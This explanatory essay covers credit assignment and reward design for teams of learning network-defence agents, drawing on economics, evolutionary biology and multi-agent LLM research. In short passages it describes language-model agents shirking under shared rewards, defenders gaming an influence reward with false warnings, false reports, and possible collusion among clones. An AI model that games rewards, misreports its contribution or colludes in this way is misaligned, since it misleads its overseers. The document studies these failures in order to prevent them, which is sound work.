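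In this example, an agent can also make itself worse off yet gain relative to its neighbour. If one of two protected agents drops its protection, its own cost rises from 185 to 200, but its neighbour's rises from 185 to 285. A selection process that compares only these two agents will copy the unprotected one.

Contagion matters more in large networks. When no other computer is protected, protecting one is worth pL(1 − q)^(n−1) to its owner, where n is the number of computers. With the numbers above, this is 180 for two computers, about 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. The April 2002 working paper by Kunreuther and Heal concludes that, as such a network grows without limit, protection with any positive cost cannot be a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. But protection is worth 200 to an agent whose neighbours are all protected. In a network of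 ten where protection costs 150, it becomes worthwhile for an agent once seven of the other nine are protected. An evolutionary search that starts with few protected agents may therefore never find protection, while one that starts with many may keep it.

Kunreuther and Heal consider fining unprotected agents, which a designer can copy by adding a penalty to the reward. In the two-agent example, a penalty slightly above 5 points makes protection worthwhile whatever the neighbour does. With ten computers and a cost of 185, the penalty would have to exceed about 108 points.

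The pattern reverses when protection also stops infections from neighbours, as a vaccine does. Each vaccinated person lowers everyone else's need for the vaccine, and Kunreuther and Heal find that at equilibrium some people are vaccinated and others are not. For defensive agents, a patch that closes a hole to every attacker resembles a vaccine, while a filter on outside traffic resembles the baggage check. To predict how many agents will adopt a defence, the designer needs to know which kind they are learning.

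A local score can also reward protection that is useless to the network. In one of Kunreuther and Heal's cases, a visible burglar alarm makes a thief choose another house. If a thief would otherwise pick one of ten houses at random and take 1,000, an alarm saves its owner an expected 100 but raises the other nine households' combined expected loss by 100, so the neighbourhood is worse off by the price of the alarm. A defender that diverts an intruder into a neighbouring zone would gain local credit in the same way. Hidden protection instead benefits others. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a concealed tracking device for stolen cars, in which owners received less than 10 percent of the total benefit, compared with exactly 10 percent for an inspector in the ten-subnet example.

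### Dividing a total among the team

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proved that, under fairly general conditions, no division of the network's points, whether into equal tenths or unequal shares, will make all ten agents inspect.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on the article, lists the theorem's assumptions. There are at least two agents. Nobody can observe individual effort, so each agent's pay can depend only on the team's total output. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, without increasing returns. Each agent cares only about its pay minus its own cost of effort, and that cost rises smoothly and never at a decreasing rate. The plan with the greatest surplus requires effort from everyone and leaves a positive surplus. The shares always add up to exactly the output, a condition known as *budget balance*. The theorem is that,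 under these assumptions, no sharing rule can make the plan with the greatest surplus a Nash equilibrium.

The ten-inspector example shows why. The network produces 130 points before subtracting the points agents spend on inspecting. If one agent stops inspecting, it saves 1 point and output falls to 127, but nobody can tell who stopped. To deter all ten agents, each agent's share must therefore fall by at least 1 point when output falls to 127, for a total of 10 points. But the shares add up to the output, so together they can fall by only 3. Border's proof applies the same reasoning to small reductions in effort. With n agents, the total of the shares would have to fall n times as fast as output to deter everyone.

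Dropping budget balance solves the problem in theory. The designer could give each agent 2 points if output reaches 130 and nothing otherwise. An agent that skips its inspection then saves 1 point but loses 2. When the target is met, the rule hands out 20 points and leaves the rest undistributed. However, it has two weaknesses for training. If no other agent inspects, an agent that does loses 1 point and the team still misses the target, so no agent has a reason to start. And if luck affects the output, all ten agents lose their reward in any episode where bad luck keeps output below 130.

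Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such schemes do not generally work when agents dislike risk. Standard RL maximizes the average reward, so this objection matters less there. It may matter more under evolutionary selection, where an agent's survival can depend on more than its average score.

Rewards in training are only numbers, so a designer has no budget to balance and can give each of the ten agents the full value of G. Holmström's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a shared reward. The theorem is a reason not to split one total among agents when the designer can observe only that total. It also doesn't cover the local rewards of Rigoni and colleagues, which use information about individual agents that Holmström's sharing rules exclude.

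### Lazy agents in a language-model team

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that shirking can arise during training even when two agents share every reward. They studied mathematics rather than network defence, using ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a calculating agent take turns on a problem. Both agents run on the same language model with different instructions. After each attempt, training gives every turn the same signal, based on the final answer.

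To measure one turn's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the words of that turn and compared its predictions for the next turn with and without the block. They expressed the difference as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near zero means the turn had almost no effect on what followed. In the untrained pair, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the calculating agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero. That agent often returned a blank or repeated the planner's text, while the planner did nearly all the work.

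The team's scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were as follows:

| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR | 78.4 |

Training brought no clear benefit. The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems, and a single score near 75 percent has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the drop is too small to show that laziness made the team worse than before training. Stronger evidence comes from the average over seven mathematics benchmarks, where ReMA scored 51.97, a single agent trained in the ordinary way scored 55.08, and Dr. MAMR scored 58.43. The second agent could evidently have contributed, so its idleness was not an efficient division of labour.

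Zhang and colleagues traced part of the laziness to a normalisation term in the training loss, the formula that training minimises. The term divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, to stop long conversations from dominating. If two attempts reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn gets a weight of one half in the shorter attempt and one quarter in the longer one. Training therefore reinforces the shorter attempt's turns twice as strongly, and attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training. Zhang and colleagues state that short attempts are also favoured when the answer is wrong, but their formula seems to imply the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty on each turn larger.

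Dr. MAMR removes the division, adds a reward for influential turns, and lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and restart. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, the full method scored 52.34, compared with 42.58 for ReMA. Putting the division back lowered the score to 47.85, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.31. Without restarts the method still scored 50.58, so restarts explain only a small part of the gain over ReMA.

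A designer of defensive agents should check the training formula for similar terms. For example, dividing an episode's reward by the number of actions could encourage defenders to act less, even if G contains no penalty for acting. I would be more cautious about copying the influence reward. Influence measures how much an agent changes its teammates' behaviour, for better or worse, so a defender that floods its neighbours with false warnings would have high influence.

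Reduced effort may not always come from training. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) examines whether language models do less independent reasoning when they expect to work with others, even without exchanging messages. It models this independence as decaying exponentially under social pressure. If defensive agents built on general language models behave this way, changing the reward won't help unless the designer also trains the agents on the new reward.

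### Testing for shirking

The most direct test is to replace an agent with a do-nothing policy, keep its teammates fixed, and measure the change in G. In CAGE Challenge 4, the replacement would choose Monitor at every step and send a constant message. The message is held constant because an agent might contribute only through its warnings. In the ten-subnet example, replacing an inspector lowers G by 2, while replacing an idler leaves G unchanged. The difference reward uses this change in G as a training signal.

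A result of zero does not prove shirking, since the agent may be an efficient backup. The designer should therefore also replace the agent with a policy that does the work.

| G when a do-nothing policy takes over | G when a working policy takes over | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same or falls | The agent contributes |
| Falls | Rises | The agent contributes, but could do more |
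| Stays the same | Rises | The agent is shirking |
| Stays the same | Stays the same or falls | Idleness is efficient, or the replacement is poor |
| Rises | Any result | The agent does more harm than good |

The designer can test whether an idle agent is a backup by disabling the teammate that normally does the job. A useful backup steps in, so G falls less than it would if both were disabled. All these comparisons need enough episodes to rule out luck. With KEEP's level of noise, a 10-point effect equals two standard errors after about 320 episodes of each version, and smaller effects need many more.

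Moving an agent to other teams shows how much of its score comes from its teammates. An idler's local score is 12.7 with nine inspectors and 10 with nine idlers. An inspector would score 12 and 9.3 in the same places, so the idler looks better in both teams. But G is 2 points higher with the inspector in either team. The designer should keep the agent in the same position on the network and compare it with a reference policy on the same scenarios. An agent may also do poorly in a new team without shirking, for example because its new teammates don't understand a private message code that its old ones had learned.

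These tests examine finished agents. To test the reward scheme itself, the designer can add idlers to a population of competent agents and see whether the idlers spread. Suppose 95 inspectors and 5 idlers are placed in random teams of ten. If policies are copied in proportion to their local scores, the idlers' share grows by about 6 percent per generation at first and passes half after just under 50 generations. If only the best 20 policies survive, the idlers spread much faster. Unless four or more idlers land in the same team, all five outscore every inspector and make up 25 percent of the next generation.

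Chance can also make a small group spread, so the designer should repeat the test several times and run a control in which the five added policies are marked copies of the competent agents. Running the test in reverse, with a few competent agents among idlers, also helps. In the example from Kunreuther and Heal, neither protected nor unprotected agents can spread from small numbers in a large population, so one test alone would mislead. For RL, which has no population to seed, the designer can start one agent from a do-nothing policy and check whether it learns to work during training.

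With a shared reward, the result depends on which agents selection compares. If it compares agents within a single team, the idlers' share changes only by chance, because teammates all receive the same score. Selection can instead keep the best 20 of the 100 policies across all ten teams. Each idler lowers its whole team's score by 2, so if the five idlers are in five different teams and luck doesn't affect the scores, all 20 survivors come from the other five teams and the idlers disappear in one generation.

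## Choosing whether individuals or teams reproduce

Discarding every team that contains an idler works when idlers are rare and luck does not affect the scores. But in most populations, nearly every team contains both inspectors and idlers, and the designer has to choose between copying the policies with the best individual scores and copying the policies from the best teams. Idlers outscore inspectors within each team, but teams with more inspectors outscore teams with fewer. An equation that George Price derived in the early 1970s separates these two effects, so the designer can see which is larger.

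### Change between teams and change within them

Let pᵢ be the share of inspectors in team i. Let wᵢ be the team's relative fitness, which is its average score divided by the average score of the whole population. If all teams are the same size and policies get copies in proportion to their local scores, the population's share of inspectors changes in one generation by

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Cov(w, p) is the covariance across teams between fitness and the share of inspectors, and it is positive when teams with more inspectors score higher. In the other term, E is the average across teams, and Δpᵢ is the difference between the share of inspectors in team i and their share among the copies made from that team. *The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the covariance as the change due to selection between groups, and the other term as the change due to selection within groups.

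*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation in a few steps. Team i supplies wᵢ times the average number of copies, and a share pᵢ + Δpᵢ of those copies inspect, so the new share of inspectors in the population is E(wp) + E(wΔp). Subtracting the old share, E(p), gives the change. Because relative fitness averages 1, E(wp) − E(p) is the covariance of w and p. The equation follows from definitions alone, so it can't be used for prediction until the designer supplies the scores.

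In the ten-subnet example, a team with k inspectors has an average score of 10 + 0.2k. Suppose the population has two teams, one with 8 inspectors and one with 2.

| | Team with 8 inspectors | Team with 2 inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's score | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Idler's score | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Team average | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Relative fitness (w) | 1.0545 | 0.9455 |
| Share of inspectors (p) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
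| Share among the team's copies | 0.7862 | 0.1846 |
| Change within the team (Δp) | −0.0138 | −0.0154 |

The change between teams is the average of 0.0545 × 0.3 and (−0.0545) × (−0.3), which is +0.0164. The change within teams is the average of 1.0545 × (−0.0138) and 0.9455 × (−0.0154), which is −0.0145. Before rounding, the two add up to +0.0018, so the inspectors' share rises from 50 to 50.18 percent.

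If the two teams have 6 and 4 inspectors instead, the change between teams is only +0.0018, while the change within them is −0.0218, so the inspectors' share falls by 0.0200, to 48 percent. Both populations contain ten inspectors and ten idlers, and differ only in how these are divided between the teams.

The ratio f summarizes this arrangement. It is the variance of p between teams divided by p̄(1 − p̄), the total variance among the agents. With average score w̄, the change between teams is 2f p̄(1 − p̄)/w̄ and the change within teams is −(1 − f) p̄(1 − p̄)/w̄. The share of inspectors therefore rises when 2f is greater than 1 − f, which means f is above one third. Here f is 0.36 for the teams with 8 and 2 inspectors and 0.04 for the teams with 6 and 4. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this fraction as the share of the total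 weight of selection that falls on the group level.

When a designer draws teams of ten at random from a large population, f averages one tenth, which is far too low for inspectors to spread. The small gain in the population whose two teams had 8 and 2 inspectors would not last either. If the designer shuffled the 20 copies into two new teams, the expected change in the following generation would be about −0.019.

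Copying whole teams unchanged removes the loss within teams, because each copy has the same share of inspectors as the original, and leaves only the positive change between teams. But copying alone cannot produce a better team than the best one already in the population, and copying the team with 8 inspectors also copies its two idlers. Improving on that team requires mutations that turn idlers into inspectors, or exchanging members between teams.

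### Blending an agent's score with its team's

The designer can also keep copying individuals but count the team's result in their fitness. Let a be the weight on the team average:

fitness = (1 − a) × local score + a × team average

Inspecting lowers an agent's local score by 0.7 and raises its team's average by 2/10 = 0.2. The agent's fitness therefore changes by −0.7(1 − a) + 0.2a, or 0.9a − 0.7, which is positive only if a is greater than 7/9, about 0.78.

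The Price equation gives the same threshold. Blending does not change the differences between teams, because the members' blended fitnesses still average to the team average, but it shrinks an idler's lead over its inspecting teammates from 1 point to 1 − a points. With randomly formed teams of ten, f is 1/10, so inspectors gain when 2 × 1/10 is greater than (1 − a) × 9/10, which requires a to exceed 7/9.

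The threshold is slightly higher in a small population, for example 0.80 with 100 policies in ten teams, but team size matters more. If teams of n come from a large population and an inspection prevents b points of loss for each point spent, the weight on the team average must exceed (n − b)/(n − 1). With b = 3, the threshold is 0.5 for teams of five and 0.98 for teams of 100, so on a large network almost all the weight has to go to the team average.

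A high weight on the team also makes fitness noisier. When a is 1, inspecting adds 0.2 to an agent's fitness. If half the population inspects, the number of inspectors among an agent's nine teammates has a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives the team average a standard deviation of 0.3. The random choice of teammates therefore affects an agent's fitness more than its own behaviour does. Testing each policy in ten different random teams reduces the standard deviation of its average fitness from 0.3 to about 0.1.

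The designer can also treat the two scores as separate objectives instead of choosing a weight. In *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, Rollins and Schrum (2017) ranked one agent above another if it was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They evolved three predators to catch two scripted prey on a grid without edges, drawing each predator from its own population. The objectives rewarded catching prey and ending close to them, measured for each predator, for the team, or for both. Each setup had 30 runs of 300 generations, and each predator played in ten random teams per generation.

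With an ordinary neural network, predators that evolved on team objectives alone caught significantly fewer prey than those that evolved on individual objectives or on both kinds, which did about equally well. Rollins and Schrum suspect that the cause was the team's distance objective, which averaged the distance of all three predators from each prey. A predator that waited far away to block an escape lowered this score for everyone, although blocking is essential on a grid where prey can run forever. This looks more like a flaw in that objective than a weakness of team rewards in general. When each network had two output modules, so that a predator could switch between chasing and supporting its teammates, the teams caught nearly all the prey under all three sets of objectives.

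Separate objectives alone would not stop free-riding in the ten-subnet example. An idler has the same team score as the inspectors on its team and a higher local score, so it ranks above them under this rule.

### Four ways to evolve a team of robots

The members of a *homogeneous team* are clones that carry the same policy, so none can gain at the expense of a teammate with a different one. If every team is homogeneous, all the variance lies between teams, f is 1, and the change within teams is zero. Members of a *heterogeneous team* carry different policies. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared both kinds of team under individual and team selection.

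They simulated ten small wheeled robots collecting tokens in an arena 50 centimetres square. A neural network with 32 connection weights controlled each robot. A small token needed one robot to move it and a large token needed at least two. The tasks were:

- *Individual foraging*: six small tokens, each worth 1 point to the robot that delivered it.
- *Cooperative foraging*: four large tokens, each worth 1 point to every member of the team, including robots that did not help.
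- *Altruistic foraging*: six small and four large tokens with the same points as before, so a robot that helped with large tokens fell behind teammates that collected small ones.

Waibel and colleagues ran each of the 12 combinations of task, team type and level of selection 20 times. Each run lasted 300 generations, and in each generation 100 teams of ten robots completed ten three-minute trials per team. They selected parents with probability proportional to fitness, and a team's fitness was the sum of its members' points. After the last generation, they tested the best team from each run 1,000 more times.

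| Team and level of selection | Individual foraging | Cooperative foraging | Altruistic foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, individuals compared | Middle | Best | Best |
| Clones, teams compared | Middle | Best | Best |
| Different policies, individuals compared | Best | Lower | Lower, mostly small tokens |
| Different policies, teams compared | Worst | Lower | Lower |

In individual foraging, teams of robots with different policies, selected individually, performed best because they allowed a wider search. A hundred such teams test 1,000 policies per generation, while a hundred teams of clones test only 100. The advantage disappeared when Waibel and colleagues equalised both the number of policies and the number of trials per policy.

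In cooperative foraging, the best homogeneous teams scored up to 70 percent higher than the best heterogeneous ones, and equalising the evaluations did not remove the difference. Waibel and colleagues also tried individual credit. They kept the total reward for moving a large token at 10 points, but gave 5 to each of the two robots that moved it instead of 1 to each of the ten robots in the team. For heterogeneous teams, selecting individuals then worked better than selecting teams, but homogeneous teams still did best. One possible reason is that a robot in a heterogeneous team has to coordinate with nine different partners, who change every generation, while a robot in a homogeneous team only has to coordinate with copies of itself.

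In altruistic foraging, rivalry between teammates affected what the robots collected. The clones again scored highest. Heterogeneous teams reached similar totals under both levels of selection, but they collected mostly small tokens when selection compared individuals and a higher proportion of large ones when it compared teams.

To test whether the missing credit caused this, Waibel and colleagues evolved different policies under individual selection and gave credit for large tokens only to the robots that moved them. After 300 generations, the teams collected a higher proportion of large tokens than of small ones. The researchers then withdrew the individual credit and gave every team member 1 point per large token. Cooperation quickly collapsed. By generation 500, the robots collected a higher proportion of small tokens, and team fitness had fallen significantly. The robots still collected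 some large tokens because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

### Why team selection was inefficient for mixed teams

Heterogeneous teams under team selection came last in individual foraging. They also came last in the other tasks once Waibel and colleagues equalised the evaluations and gave individual credit. To create each new robot, their procedure picked two teams according to their scores, drew one member at random from each, and combined or copied the members' policies, so it did not keep successful teams intact. A useless robot on a good team therefore had the same chance of reproducing as the teammate that did the work, and a good robot on a bad team had little chance. The new robots then went into new mixed teams.

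Team selection is much weaker when teams are mixed at random than when they are made of clones. In the ten-subnet example, clones of an inspector average 12 points and clones of an idler average 10, a difference of 2. In random mixed teams, an inspector's team averages only 0.2 points more than an idler's, and the nine other policies add noise to that difference. Mixed teams let the designer test ten times as many policies, but the designer learns very little about each.

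When team members were clones, selecting individuals rather than teams made no significant difference in any task. If selection is proportional to fitness, a team's chance of reproducing equals the sum of its members' chances, and all the members carry the same policy. Other selection rules could favour policies with a high maximum fitness but a low average, but Waibel and colleagues found no such effect when they selected the best 30 percent.

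These results are a strong reason to try clones first when agents must cooperate and credit is uncertain, but they don't show that clones are best for network defence. None of the three tasks rewarded specialisation, and the study didn't test teams whose members were similar but not identical. Waibel and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The controllers were also tiny compared with those of a modern defensive agent.

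### Kin selection and group selection

Biologists have long disagreed about how to explain behaviour that harms an individual but benefits its group. Under group selection, or multilevel selection, the behaviour spreads because groups with many cooperators succeed. Under *kin selection*, it spreads because it benefits relatives, who tend to carry the same behaviour. Hamilton's rule, which summarises the kin account, is that a behaviour spreads if rb > c, where c is the actor's loss, b is the benefit to others, and r is relatedness. In the ten-subnet example, r measures how much more often an inspector's teammates inspect than an idler's teammates do.

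The two accounts give identical answers there. An inspector loses 0.7 points and gives its nine teammates 2.7 points in total, so inspectors spread only if r exceeds 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. In the population with 8 and 2 inspectors, 64 percent of an inspector's teammates inspect, compared with 36 percent of an idler's, so r is about 0.29, just above the threshold. With 6 and 4 inspectors, r is −0.07, because inspectors have slightly fewer inspecting teammates than idlers do. The exact changes calculated from these two values of r are +0.0018 and −0.0200, the same as before.

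Gardner argues that this always happens, because both accounts split the same quantity, the covariance between behaviour and fitness, and differ only in where they split it. In his view, the long debate was about two descriptions of one process. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* reports that most biologists accept that the two accounts are formally equivalent, but that the number of dissenters has grown.

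In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, van Veelen (2020) accepts that Hamilton's rule gets the direction of selection right when the effect of one agent's cooperation does not depend on how many others cooperate. But he argues that when cooperation helps only if enough agents cooperate, no meaningful definition of costs and benefits makes the rule work in every case.

A change to the ten-subnet example illustrates the problem. Suppose the inspections form a coordinated sweep, which adds 3 points to every subnet if at least eight agents take part and nothing otherwise. Each inspector still pays 1 point. Two populations of three teams start with equal numbers of inspectors and idlers:

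| Inspectors in the three teams | Share of inspectors before | Share after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 and 3 | 50% | 51.4% |
| 7, 7 and 1 | 50% | 47.4% |

The variance between teams and the value of r are the same in both populations, so no fixed values of b and c can predict a rise in one and a fall in the other. One can calculate different values for each population once the outcome is known, but van Veelen regards this as reverse engineering. He also argues that the Price equation's use of regression coefficients forces non-linear processes into a linear form. Gardner replies to this kind of criticism that the equation does not assume linearity, because the slope of the best-fitting straight line correctly describes selection however poor the fit.

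A designer can use the Price equation to measure what happened in a generation without settling this dispute, but predicting the next generation is riskier. If protection has thresholds, the designer needs to simulate the actual mix of teams, because a prediction based on average relatedness may get the direction of change wrong.

Researchers have not settled on simple equivalence either. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection, 68 of which discussed equivalence. In 39 of these, the answer depended on the case or the model. Another 14 accepted formal equivalence but held that the accounts explain different things, 12 affirmed equivalence without that reservation, and 3 rejected it.

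Martins and Nomura also warn that a between-group term does not by itself show why a group succeeds. In individual foraging, a team with several skilled robots scores well even though the robots do not cooperate. A positive change between teams in an evolutionary run is therefore not evidence of teamwork, and the designer would still need to test whether the members do better together than with other partners.

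### Keeping related policies together

Martins and Nomura distinguish models in which groups are only the setting where individuals compete from models in which groups multiply or die out. Selection can favor cooperation without copying whole teams. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes a model in which only individuals reproduce and their offspring join the same group. A group that reaches a certain size can split in two, and another group then dies out. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often.

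Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, studied a scheme that a designer could copy more directly. Each new group descends from an old one, chosen in proportion to its average fitness. The old members compete for places in the new group, and then a fraction m of all individuals moves to random groups. Less movement keeps related policies together. When selection is weak, the relatedness between two members of a group of n is

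r = (1 − m)² / (n − (n − 1)(1 − m)²)

For teams of ten, moving 10 percent of the policies in each generation gives r = 0.30, and moving 20 percent gives 0.15. The threshold for the original ten-subnet example is 0.26, so inspectors should spread if the designer moves fewer than about 12 percent. This estimate assumes many teams and small differences in fitness. It also covers partly mixed teams, which Waibel and colleagues did not test.

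Conditional cooperation lowers the relatedness threshold further. Schonmann and colleagues modelled altruists that cooperate in the first round and continue only if enough group members cooperated in the previous round. With one round, relatedness had to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. With many rounds, it could be well below 10 percent for modest benefits, since altruists stop cooperating in groups with too many defectors. Defensive agents could follow such a rule only if they could observe or report who had inspected, and they would then gain from false reports.

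### Evolving single rules or whole rule sets

The same choice arises inside one intrusion detector. Evolutionary methods can search for detection rules, such as one that raises an alert when a successful login follows many failed ones. In the *Michigan style*, named after John Holland's university, each member of the population is a single rule, and the rules together form the detector. In the *Pittsburgh style*, which Stephen Smith introduced at the University of Pittsburgh in 1980, each member is a complete rule set, and whole sets compete.

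Suppose detection rules are tested on 100 recorded attacks on a network. Rules A and B each detect the same 90, and rule C detects only the other 10. If the designer keeps the two rules with the most detections, A and B survive and together miss ten attacks. If pairs of rules compete instead, A and C beat A and B because they detect all 100. Selecting whole sets rewards a rule for detecting attacks that the others miss, which its own detection count does not measure.

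Reproducing whole rule sets has the same disadvantages as reproducing whole teams. A set of 20 rules gets a single score, so a useless rule can spread if the rest of its set is good. Each evaluation also requires running all 20 rules on the traffic to get that one score.

Michigan-style systems can protect rare but useful rules by dividing the credit for each attack among all the rules that detect it. In a population of 20, if 18 rules that detect the common attacks share 90 points and two copies of C share 10, every rule earns 5 and the common-attack rules stop spreading. Sharing credit this way keeps C in the population without testing whole sets of rules. It works less well when a rule is useful only in combination with another, such as when one rule finds suspicious machines and another decides which to isolate. Either style also needs a penalty for false alarms, or a rule that flags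 all traffic will outcompete the others.

### Teams of learned agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems built on language models also change at more than one level, although they mostly revise teams instead of breeding them. *EvoTeam* (2026) describes a system that examines the record of each task and updates the team's roster, the rules for handing work between agents, and the skills of individual agents. Agents keep their skills when they move to other teams, but the handoff rules stay with the team.

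*EVOCHAMBER* (2026) deals with a problem close to that of rule C. For each task, it assembles a team of three from a pool of agents with different histories. It fills the three places by different criteria, because always choosing the agents with the best records would give all the experience to the strongest agents and the pool would lose its variety. One criterion favours agents that have seen few tasks of the same kind, using a factor of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number seen. It also considers how much the agent's style overlaps with that of the two already chosen. A designer of defensive agents could reserve a place in each test team in the same way, so that one bad early result does not eliminate a policy.

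Neither procedure copies successful teams as units, so neither repeats Waibel and colleagues' comparison. Other methods combine learning and selection. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes populations in which each agent learns by gradient steps and a strong agent's clone occasionally replaces a weaker agent. For defenders, the scoring can go wrong in either learning or replacement. Agents that learn from a shared reward may still lose their cooperative behaviour if the replacement step ranks them by local score.

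The title of *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) indicates that this field also uses kin selection. Inclusive fitness adds an individual's effects on others, weighted by relatedness, to its effect on itself. In the ten-subnet example, inspecting would change a reward based on inclusive fitness by −0.7 + 2.7r, where r is relatedness. The change is +2 for clones (r = 1), as under the collective score, and −0.7 for unrelated agents (r = 0), as under the local score.

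### Should defensive agents be clones?

Clones suit a network where the agents do similar work. Using them removes rivalry between teammates, lets any agent take over from another, and leaves the designer with one policy to train and check instead of five. It does not guarantee good behaviour, because all the clones in a team may be idle, and clones may also collude more easily.

The main drawback of clonal teams is that their members cannot specialise by inheritance alone. This matters in CAGE Challenge 4, where the defenders' areas differ and the most valuable zones change with the mission phase. Clones can still behave differently if the policy receives the agent's position as an input, or if agents learn after deployment. A network with several modules, like the one Rollins and Schrum used for their predators, could also let each clone switch roles. But a single policy has to contain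 the behaviour for every role, so a mutation that helps in one zone may do harm in another. KEEP avoids this conflict because it has a separate policy for each position.

Identical defenders also share weaknesses. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of defeating any given policy, and the attacker tries it against five defenders.

| Result of the attack | Five clones | Five policies with unrelated weaknesses |
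|---|---|---|
| Defeats all five defenders | 10% | 0.001% |
| Defeats at least one | 10% | 41% |
| Average number defeated | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Giving the defenders different policies almost rules out a total failure but makes it more likely that at least one of them fails. In this example, the clones therefore do better in a weakest-link task. Different policies are much safer if the defenders back one another up, so that the attacker has to defeat all of them.

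If an attacker can study the defenders, a method that gets past one clone is likely to work against the rest, whereas different policies may each require a new method. However, policies trained in the same simulator against the same attacker are likely to have related weaknesses. The designer should measure this overlap by collecting attacks that defeat one policy and replaying them against the others.

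A sensible first experiment is to evolve teams of clones, selected on their collective score, and to use many such teams, as Waibel and colleagues recommend, to avoid settling too early on a mediocre policy. The designer can then test teams whose members have different policies, using the same number of simulated episodes. If specialised defenders protect the network better, or shared weaknesses make clones too risky, the designer will need a mixed team. Selection should then take into account each policy's own contribution as well as the team's score.

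## Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

A policy's own contribution is the gap between how well the network did with that policy and how well it would have done without it. The *difference reward*, written D, measures this gap for agent i:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without agent i)

Here z is everything the agents did and everything that happened on the network during the episode. G(z) is the team's actual score. The subtracted term is a *counterfactual*, the score in a hypothetical episode without agent i. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewards of this kind in 1999.

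Deleting a defender from a simulation can be awkward, because its zone and users are still there. The designer can instead replace the defender's behaviour with a fixed default, cᵢ:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)

The term z₋ᵢ is the part of the episode that agent i does not influence. In CAGE Challenge 4, a natural default is the do-nothing policy used in the test for shirking.

In the ten-subnet example, the default is to stay idle, so an inspector receives +2 and an idler receives 0. Inspectors receive more than idlers on the same team under D, but not under the local score or the shared reward. With nine inspectors and one idler, the ten rewards add up to 18, while G is 118. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to D because D doesn't divide a total among the agents.

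### Why raising D raises G

A reward is *factored* if any change by one agent that raises its own reward also raises the collective score. D has this property for every G and every fixed default. Suppose agent i changes its behaviour, which turns z into z′, while everything it does not influence stays the same. Then

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)] − [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)]
= G(z′) − G(z)

The subtracted term cancels because it does not depend on what agent i did. The proof doesn't require G to be a good score, so any error in G carries over to D. With the mistaken 4-point deduction for an inspection, for example, each inspector's D is −1.

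The proof requires a counterfactual that agent i cannot affect, which is easy to get wrong when agents react to one another. Suppose a defender sends a false warning and a teammate responds with a needless Restore. If the designer removes the defender but keeps the teammate's recorded actions, the Restore lowers both terms, so the defender is not penalized for causing it. The designer should instead rerun the episode from the start with the default policy in the defender's place and let the teammates respond to it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which trains teams of language models, similarly requires that the counterfactual not depend on what the removed agent did in the current attempt.

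Factoredness can also be a matter of degree. *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) compares pairs of situations that differ only in one agent's behaviour. The degree of factoredness is the share of pairs in which the agent's reward and G change in the same direction. In the ten-subnet example, this share is 1 for D and for the shared reward, and 0 for the local score, which falls whenever an agent starts to inspect.

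### Learnability and the noise from teammates

The shared reward is factored too, so factoredness alone can't be the reason to prefer D. The advantage of D is its *learnability*, which is how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own behaviour rather than on that of the others. Agogino and Tumer define it as

λᵢ(z) = E[ |g(z) − g(z₋ᵢ + z′ᵢ)| ÷ |g(z) − g(z′₋ᵢ + zᵢ)| ]

where g is agent i's reward, z′ is another situation drawn at random, and E is the average over many such draws. The numerator is the change in reward when agent i switches to its behaviour in z′ and the others stay the same. The denominator is the change when the others switch and agent i stays the same.

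For example, let agent i be idle in z and inspect in z′, and let three more of its teammates inspect in z′ than in z. For this one draw, the ratios are:

| Reward | Factored | Change from agent i's own switch | Change from the teammates' switch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local score | No | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Shared reward | Yes | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| D | Yes | 2 | 0 | Unlimited |

The noise from teammates grows with the size of the team. Suppose an agent has nine teammates, and each one's contribution to G varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their total then has a standard deviation of 2 × √9 = 6, while the agent's own choice to inspect changes G by 2. With the shared reward, the agent needs about 72 episodes of inspecting and 72 of idling for the difference in average reward to equal two standard errors. With 99 teammates, the noise is about 20 points and the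 agent needs about 790 episodes of each. D subtracts the teammates' contributions, so one episode of each is enough.

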